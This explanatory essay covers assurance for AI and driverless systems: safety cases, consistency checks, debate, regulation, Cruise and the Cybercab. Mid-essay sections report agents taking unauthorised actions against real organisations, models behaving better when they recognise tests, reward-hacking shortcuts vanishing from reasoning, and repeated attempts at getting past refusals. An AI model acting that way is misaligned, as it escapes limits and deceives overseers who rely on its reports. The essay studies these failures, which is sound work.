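The US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards arise in the environment, so nobody can call software safe without knowing which aircraft it will control. A developer that releases a language model is in effect offering software by itself. One customer may use it to write birthday messages and another to summarise medical notes, and the developer cannot list the hazards of uses that nobody has thought of yet.

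The developer can leave identifying the hazards to whoever builds a product on the model, which works fairly well for narrow products. Utah's acne pilot, for example, limits the AI to low-risk creams and gels, so someone can list most of what might go wrong. But many people use general chatbots directly rather than through a narrower product.

Alternatively, the developer can train the model to follow general rules, or add a guard that enforces them. But the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it. If someone asks a model to rewrite a passage, the guard may not be able to distinguish a non-native speaker from a plagiarist. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such guards give only weak assurance. They add that a general tool faces more demands than any single product built on it, so it should have stronger assurance.

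Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000. A clinic that makes 50 requests a day could get a harmful answer every 200 days, while a service that handles a billion requests a day could give 100,000 daily.

Agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, can also cause harm outside their assigned task. The *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes one case. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, giving the agents access to the open internet and disabling some safety filters. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team discovered this after detecting unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour. A score based only on whether the agents solved the challenge would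 not have reflected these actions.

### Answers a machine can check

The missing oracle matters less when an answer is easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct, no matter who or what found the numbers.

Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated definitions and axioms by fixed rules of logic. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Doubling the size multiplies the work by eight with the method taught in schools, whose exponent is 3, and by about 4.8 if the exponent is 9/4. Many researchers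 had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

The exponent is the part of the result formalised in Lean. Lean can verify the proof, so readers do not need to trust the model that found the exponent, but they do need to validate the formal statement by confirming that it matches what mathematicians mean by "exponent". The exponent leaves out fixed overheads, so it does not show how fast the method would run on grids of ordinary size.

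Unlike the proofs about neural networks discussed earlier, this check covers a single answer rather than the system that produced it, so each answer needs its own check. For many important questions, such as which treatment is best for a patient, no such check exists.

### Catching contradictions

An examiner who does not know the right answer may still notice that two answers cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to test Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

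Even a beginner knows some rules that these ratings should follow. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the rating. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board should not change it either. Leela's ratings usually followed these rules, but among 200,000 pawnless positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.5 in about 180 (0.09 percent). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to zero.

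When Leela searched eight times as many positions before each rating, the failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers found up to nine times as many severe contradictions when they looked for them deliberately instead of choosing positions at random. Like scenario tests of cars, this method finds faults but does not measure how common they are in ordinary play.

The researchers also asked two language models to forecast future events. The table shows how often each model's answers contradicted one another by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

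| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6 percent | 10.9 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8 percent | 12.5 percent | 17.3 percent |
| Totals never fall over time, and record times never rise | 42.0 percent | 16.0 percent | Not tested |
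| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6 percent | 58.8 percent | 68.6 percent |

Both models are now old, so the figures do not describe current ones. The more important result is in the last column, where the instruction nearly eliminated the contradictions it was aimed at but did not improve the other two measures. A developer could therefore train a model to pass a published set of checks without making it more consistent in general.

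In a third experiment, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data and asked whether each should get bail. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's record worse. This is clear evidence of a fault, even without knowing what the defendants would have done if released.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. A forecaster that answered "50 percent" to every question would pass the tests of opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule, but would be useless. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2025) measured contradictions by the profit a gambler could make from them. For example, if a model gives both an event and its opposite a 60 percent chance, a gambler could sell it a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, pay out one dollar whatever happens,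 and keep 20 cents. Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast more accurately. Consistency may therefore be a useful early sign of accuracy, at least until developers start training models to score well on it.

### Weaker judges of stronger models

A judge who could not answer a question alone may still be able to tell who has the better argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of a strong model argue for different answers to questions about a story. The judges could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent.

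Debate may help less as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. On a chess-style rating scale, a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91 percent. With a gap that size, they estimated that the weaker overseer would succeed in about 52 percent of debates, but in only 9 to 14 percent of the other games, one of which involved finding a deliberately hidden flaw in code.

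These experiments rely on tasks whose answers the researchers already know, because otherwise they could not score the judges. The results therefore carry over only if judges make similar mistakes on questions that nobody can answer. A strong model might also learn which mistakes its judges tend to make. It would then seem to improve as it became better at persuading them.

### Models that recognise a test

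Language models can sometimes recognise an evaluation from its wording or its artificial situation, and they may behave differently when they do. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

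When a model recognises a test, its results can be misleading, though they are not always. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence of this problem. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

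Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it thinks a situation is real. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent. If the model mistakes a tenth of real situations for tests, its misbehaviour rate in use will be 4.5 percent. More tests of the same kind would only make the testers more confident in the 1 percent figure.

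Both studies predate the current models, which can probably recognise tests at least as well. Testers can make their tests more realistic or examine a random sample of real use, though some dangers are too serious to study that way. Developers now address the problem in their safety assessments. For example, the weapons section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

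### When a penalty changes what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a supervisor can look there for signs of cheating. A training run that Google described in October 2026 shows how easily developers can spoil this evidence. A penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

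*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. A supervisor who relied on the written reasoning would have noticed 888 at the start and about 801 at the end, an apparent improvement of 10 percent. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459.

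This run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The cause is fairly clear, however, because in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for several similar mistakes ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It argues that this training could hide misbehaviour in current models, and that later models could inherit the problem if developers train them on the earlier models' reasoning. But it acknowledges that Anthropic's published risk report relies little on written reasoning.

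*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be welcome, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the testers checked for cheating. Inspecting the finished work gives better evidence than looking for admissions in the reasoning.

### The argument that a model cannot do harm

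Safety cases for advanced models commonly use one of three arguments. The inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. The control argument is that the model could cause the harm, but safeguards would prevent it. The trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause the harm even though it could.

The simplest argument is that a model is unable to cause the harm in question, which does not depend on safeguards or on the model's intentions. Barrett and colleagues (2025) examine an inability argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The argument's top claim, that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on two sub-claims. The first is that, even without safeguards, the model would not in any realistic setting help attackers who use conventional methods. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds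 of attack.

Barrett and colleagues calculated how confident an assessor must be in each part of the case, using a fragment with seven parts that all had to be true. To be 95 percent confident in the whole fragment, the assessor must be 99.3 percent confident in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the assessor is only 95 percent confident in each part, confidence in the whole falls to 70 percent. To reach 95 percent for a case with 50 such parts, the assessor would need to be about 99.9 percent confident in each. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify such figures, especially for claims about what attackers will do in future.

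The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the case fails if any one of them does. A second, independent argument for the same claim would help. If each argument has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, there is only a 4 percent chance that both are wrong. Test results that depend on the same method of questioning the model would not be independent.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities by having language models act as a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce than those of human experts. However, if the models all miss the same thing about what language models can do, reproducing the estimates will not correct the error. The researchers still think the exercise is worthwhile because it shows developers which doubts to deal with first.

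### How quickly the premise can lapse

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

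GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which implies, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent under the same conditions. The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

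The test had three limitations. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing safeguards matter when judging the public version of the model, but they don't affect an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards. The other two limitations leave some room to dispute whether the setting was realistic. Even so, no developer could responsibly base a safety case for these models on their inability to help attackers.

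Two outside assessments of GPT-6 Astra show why the wording of such claims matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI later found, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the same model could break into a network whose design had passed a security review. The two findings need not conflict, because the targets were different. But a safety case that claimed only that the model could not attack "hardened" systems would have been too vague for anyone to tell whether AISI's result refuted it.

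An inability case should therefore specify the test result that would invalidate it, and developers should repeat the test for every new model. Even then, the case depends on how well the testers get the model to do its best. A weak result may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers used poor instructions or tools.

### From inability to safeguards

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI's framework gives this rating to a model that can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had received the lower rating of "High". AISI considers its December results consistent with a Critical rating.

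OpenAI's argument for releasing the model therefore depends on control. In tests using requests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent, according to OpenAI, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but repeated attempts can still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is not a complete attack. OpenAI also monitors accounts and makes the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk. An assessor needs to know how often all these safeguards fail together, which the refusal rate does not show.

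### What the laboratories publish

The leading laboratories now publish long safety documents with their models. OpenAI bases part of its argument for GPT-6 Astra on monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning. It also relies on an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and can block it even from internal use. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which is more than 90 pages long, covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It also describes tests by outside organisations and lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model.

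Anthropic went further towards a structured argument in a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. It claimed, among other things, that its models were poor at deception on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals. For both claims, Anthropic considered whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. It also admitted that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the models' full abilities. In safety-case terms, this doubt is a defeater that Anthropic identified but did not resolve.

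METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. This kind of review is useful because reviewers assess the conclusion and the reasons for it separately. If a reviewer accepts the conclusion for different reasons, the company's own argument may not hold for its next model.

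Other outsiders have looked for what is missing. Cheng points out that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals has no goal for alignment. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures it did not yet exist.

Bloomfield and Rushby criticised the weak assurance in AI safety frameworks. They objected in particular to dealing with problems by adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI's monitoring is a step towards the separate checkers they favour. But a monitor that depends on the model's written reasoning could miss shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention, like those that became more common in Google's training run.

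## What would give the public good reason to believe the argument?

Few people will read a safety case, and most who tried could not tell a sound one from a flawed one. People still have to decide whether to get into a driverless taxi or accept a program's reading of their scan. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who discussed public trust in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, distinguishes being trusted from deserving trust. A company deserves trust if it is competent, honest and reliable, whatever people think of it. Advertising that persuades people to trust an unsafe car harms them, so the aim should be to help people trust the companies that deserve it and distrust the others.

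The Horizon prosecutions are an example of misplaced trust. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Branch managers could not easily get such evidence, because the Post Office and its supplier held the records.

### What a non-expert can check

Someone who cannot judge a safety argument can still find out who reviewed it and whether the reviewers would have lost anything by rejecting it. An approval is informative only if an unsafe system would probably have failed the review. Suppose half the systems submitted to a reviewer are unsafe, and the reviewer approves every safe one. If the reviewer also approves 90 percent of the unsafe ones, an approved system has only a 53 percent chance of being safe. If the reviewer approves 20 percent of the unsafe ones, the chance is 83 percent. Regulators should therefore publish their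 refusals as well as their approvals.

Published evidence helps even people who never look at it, because rivals, journalists and academics can check it for mistakes. Outsiders could check Waymo's safety claims because the company publishes its mileage. But O'Neill warns that openness achieves little if nobody can assess what is published, and a company can publish many figures and omit the one that matters.

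Incident reports show whether a system is doing as well as its safety case predicted. Reporting has to be compulsory, and regulators need other sources too. NHTSA, for example, learned from the media about the Waymo that drove around a school bus in Atlanta.

Liability gives a company a financial reason to find faults before its customers do. It works less well for harms that victims cannot detect, or that would cost more than the company owns. A regulator's power to withdraw approval reassures people only if they believe the regulator would use it.

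### What 84 people in Britain wanted to see

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops on the "careful and competent" standard for driverless cars. Researchers held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The 84 participants questioned an expert, saw casualty figures, and discussed driving scenarios and types of evidence. They answered surveys before and after.

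Before the workshops, 37.9 percent thought the standard was a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars, and 44.8 percent were unsure. Afterwards, 72.6 percent thought it reasonable and 16.7 percent were unsure. The sample was small and did not represent the country, so these figures are better evidence of how people's views change than of what the British public thinks.

Part of the change came from how the organisers explained the phrase. Many participants initially took "careful and competent" to mean an average driver, which most of them found unacceptable. Support grew after they saw a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average. The researchers acknowledge that the graph may have won more support than the words alone would have. Participants endorsed a high standard, and they might not endorse it if a regulator interpreted the phrase less strictly.

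The public may also expect more than any careful driver achieves. When the organisers described a crash, participants rarely accepted any excuse and said a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. If the public reasons the same way, even a car that meets the standard will seem to have failed it after its first serious crash.

Asked which one kind of evidence they would trust most, participants answered as follows.

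| Evidence | Participants |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Collision, injury and death figures from real use | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare situations | 8 |
| Explanations of how the system works | 6 |
| Experience from public trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

No participant wanted companies to "mark their own homework". About two in five chose independent certification or audit, more than chose any other kind of evidence. People who cannot evaluate the evidence themselves have good reason to rely on a qualified judge with nothing to gain. Participants suggested the Department for Transport and its agencies for this role. They do not sell cars, but the department also wants to bring the industry to Britain, so it is not fully independent. One participant would trust any government communication about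 the cars' safety, assuming that somebody had done all the testing, but whether that trust is well placed depends on whether the testing was done.

### How much risk is acceptable?

British workplace safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a second scanner would cost a shuttle company £1 million and have a one in four chance of preventing a death. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the scanner is worth £500,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under *Edwards*, the company would probably have to fit it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not usually grossly disproportionate.

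French railways have used a different principle: a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. This is easier to check, but it accepts the old level of risk even if that level was high. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a one in 10,000 chance of death a year as the highest risk that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. About one person in 10,000 dies on American roads each year, so a car that was only as safe as American drivers would already be at that limit.

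The two principles work best together. A company whose cars were already safer than human drivers would still have to fix a fault that made them pass stopped school buses, unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

#### When the average improves but some people lose

Suppose a town has 100 serious road injuries a year, 80 to people in cars and 20 to pedestrians. After driverless cars arrive, 40 people in cars and 30 pedestrians are injured. The total has fallen by 30 percent, but pedestrians face 50 percent more risk, and those who never use the cars get no benefit. They could reasonably reject an argument based on the town's overall safety. A regulator should therefore require separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and other groups, and ask the company to reduce any new risk even when the average is good.

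#### Why people ask for more than "slightly better"

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. The researchers compared the risks that the two groups accepted equally often, and estimated that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of what it was at the time.

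Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people and also found that people demand extremely high levels of safety from self-driving cars. They attribute these demands to two biases: people are less forgiving of algorithms than of other people, and most drivers think they are better than average. Drivers who think this have little reason to switch to a car that is only slightly safer than average, even though many of them must be wrong about their own ability.

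Ignorance of the existing risk may contribute too. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a British survey in which 92 percent of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023. The average guess was less than half the official figure.

But a demand for a large margin can also be rational, because the claimed figure might be wrong. Suppose a company says its cars have 20 percent less risk than human drivers, and a passenger thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the evidence is flawed and the cars are really three times as dangerous as human drivers. The expected risk is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.02 times the human level. If the company instead claims its cars are five times as safe, the same doubt gives an expected risk of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.48 times the human level. Better assurance would reduce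 the doubt, and so reduce the margin a reasonable passenger should demand.

### The cost of waiting

A strict standard can also lead to deaths, though nobody can identify the people who would have lived under a looser one. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They calculated deaths under many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all cases, and in some cases it saved over half a million more American lives over 30 years.

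These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because mass-market driverless cars did not arrive when the scenarios assumed. The argument also depends on early release leading to better cars and not to a backlash. Suppose human drivers would kill 3,500 people a year on the miles that driverless cars could take over. Cars 10 percent safer would save 350 lives a year, or 1,750 over five years. If cars 75 percent safer were ready after that, they would save 2,625 lives a year. If a backlash then kept those cars off the road for one year, more people would die as a result than the five years of early release had saved.

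The case for waiting is weakest when a company already has strong evidence of a large benefit, such as Waymo's evidence of fewer injuries in some American cities, and much stronger when the claimed benefit is small and the evidence comes only from the company. A small, closely watched release avoids the worst harms of both waiting and a full release, provided someone outside the company can stop it.

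### Approval by an authority

In the UN system, a government authority evaluates the manufacturer's argument. Under the new driving regulation, a manufacturer must write a safety case and have a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities it uses to find and control hazards throughout the product's life. The authority audits the management system, reviews the safety case and checks that the manufacturer's scenarios cover foreseeable conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria and that the cars must record safety data. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report significant safety events.

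These duties are not yet in force. According to the notice the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July, the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, which means about the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A parallel set of rules, for a group of countries that includes the United States and China, is not binding.

Because the regulation prescribes no fixed tests, much depends on the authority's judgement. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, as Inside Global Tech explains. If one authority is lenient or short of experts, its mistakes can affect road safety in all the other countries that apply the regulation.

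Officials are still finding gaps. Documents from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rulemaking, include a British paper listing requirements that have no instructions for assessing them. Japan raised concerns about cars driven entirely by a single AI model, because investigators may be unable to reproduce the model's decisions or find the cause of a crash. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as a beginning but says they do not definitively validate the technology.

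### Self-certification and the Cybercab

American carmakers can sell a car without the government's prior approval. According to NHTSA, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates vehicles that appear not to. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to the opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply.

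Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a precedent for Tesla's certification of the Cybercab. In 2022, Amazon's Zoox certified its own vehicle, which has no manual controls. After about two years of dispute with NHTSA, Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. It received one in summer 2026 that limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. If Tesla's certification stands, no such limit will apply to the Cybercab. NHTSA is rewriting the standards to suit driverless cars but says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

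Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. In one, NHTSA asked how a car without pedals meets a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline, but the public version of its reply is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists of an earlier Tesla response in another investigation.

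The agency's staff can read the Cybercab file but the public cannot, so the public cannot tell whether Tesla has a good answer. Parts of the file may contain real trade secrets, but it is hard to see why Tesla's interpretation of a public rule about brake pedals should be one of them.

A good answer would still leave open the more important question of how safely the automated system drives, which no federal rule covered as of May 2026. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, so a Cybercab could meet all of them and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

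Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At a hearing reported by Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not have to submit them routinely. His objection is sound, because a regulator that asks for a safety case only after a crash cannot use it to prevent that crash. A House panel advanced the bill in February 2026. A separate bill, described in Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, would apply self-certification with a safety case to heavy commercial vehicles.

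### Europe's mixture

The EU's AI Act uses both self-assessment and outside assessment. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment and eligibility for public benefits, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor if the provider has not followed recognised standards. AI in medical devices falls under the existing device rules, which require outside assessment for all but the lowest-risk products. The Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle-approval law.

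A city that built its own benefits model, as Amsterdam did, could also be the one assessing it. People wrongly flagged by such a model are less able to tell that something has gone wrong than people hit by a car, yet they may have less protection from outside checks.

The Act originally applied these high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

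Outside assessment is not always independent either. The assessors of European medical devices are usually private organisations that the manufacturer chooses and pays. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. An audit of a company's procedures can miss what the company actually does, and the same could happen under the UN regulation.

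### How Cruise lost its permit

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise showed it a video that ended before the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported that internet problems had probably interrupted the video in some meetings, and that staff who knew about the dragging had relied on the video to show it instead of mentioning it.

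On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million for submitting incomplete crash reports to NHTSA. That year it also admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

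A human driver had started the crash, and Cruise could have presented the dragging as a serious fault that it was fixing. Instead it left the dragging out, and because most of the evidence for the safety of its cars came from Cruise itself, regulators then had reason to doubt all of that evidence. O'Neill argues that deception damages trust more than secrecy. A regulator can allow for information that a company openly withholds, but not for a gap it does not know about.

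The DMV found the omission because it could compare information with another agency, and it could act because Cruise needed a state permit. The SELF DRIVE Act would override state laws on driverless vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The bill could remove the power the DMV used to stop Cruise, unless Congress gave NHTSA an equally quick way to suspend a service.

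### Who pays the reviewer, and what may the reviewer see?

Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. The House committee's report cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of those employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Regulators delegate because companies have more experts and pay them better. Regulators' shortage of expertise is worse with AI, since a company may be the only organisation that understands its own model.

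A levy on developers could pay for reviewers without letting each developer choose its own. The regulator would collect the money, appoint the reviewers and rotate them. It could also share specialists with other countries and restrict how soon reviewers may take jobs at companies they have reviewed.

The rule on commercial secrecy should be narrower than the one Tesla has relied on. A company could mark particular passages as confidential and justify each one, while the regulator published the rest. Reviewers would see the complete file and publish their conclusions, noting where they disagreed and what the company refused to show them. Crash counts, mileage, software versions and the main claims of a safety case should rarely be secret, because outsiders cannot check a safety record without them. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter complaining that Tesla appeared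 to have promoted its driver-assistance system with misleading statistics, and that NHTSA's data had dangerous gaps.

Investigators should also be separate from the officials who approved the system, because a regulator investigating a system it approved may have to admit that it missed a fault. The Department for Transport plans an independent investigation function for driverless vehicles in Britain, alongside a regulator that monitors them in use.

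### Redress when the argument was wrong

Some approved systems will still harm people, and the victims should not have to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Europe's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. They could help someone injured by a driverless car, but generally not someone who lost benefits after a false fraud alert.

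That person needs other protections. The agency should explain that software flagged the claim and why, keep paying while a caseworker who can overrule the software reviews it, and compensate for mistakes. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government offered wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for a full settlement. If an agency had to pay promptly for each wrongful accusation, it would also have to count them, which would give it the error rate its records now lack.
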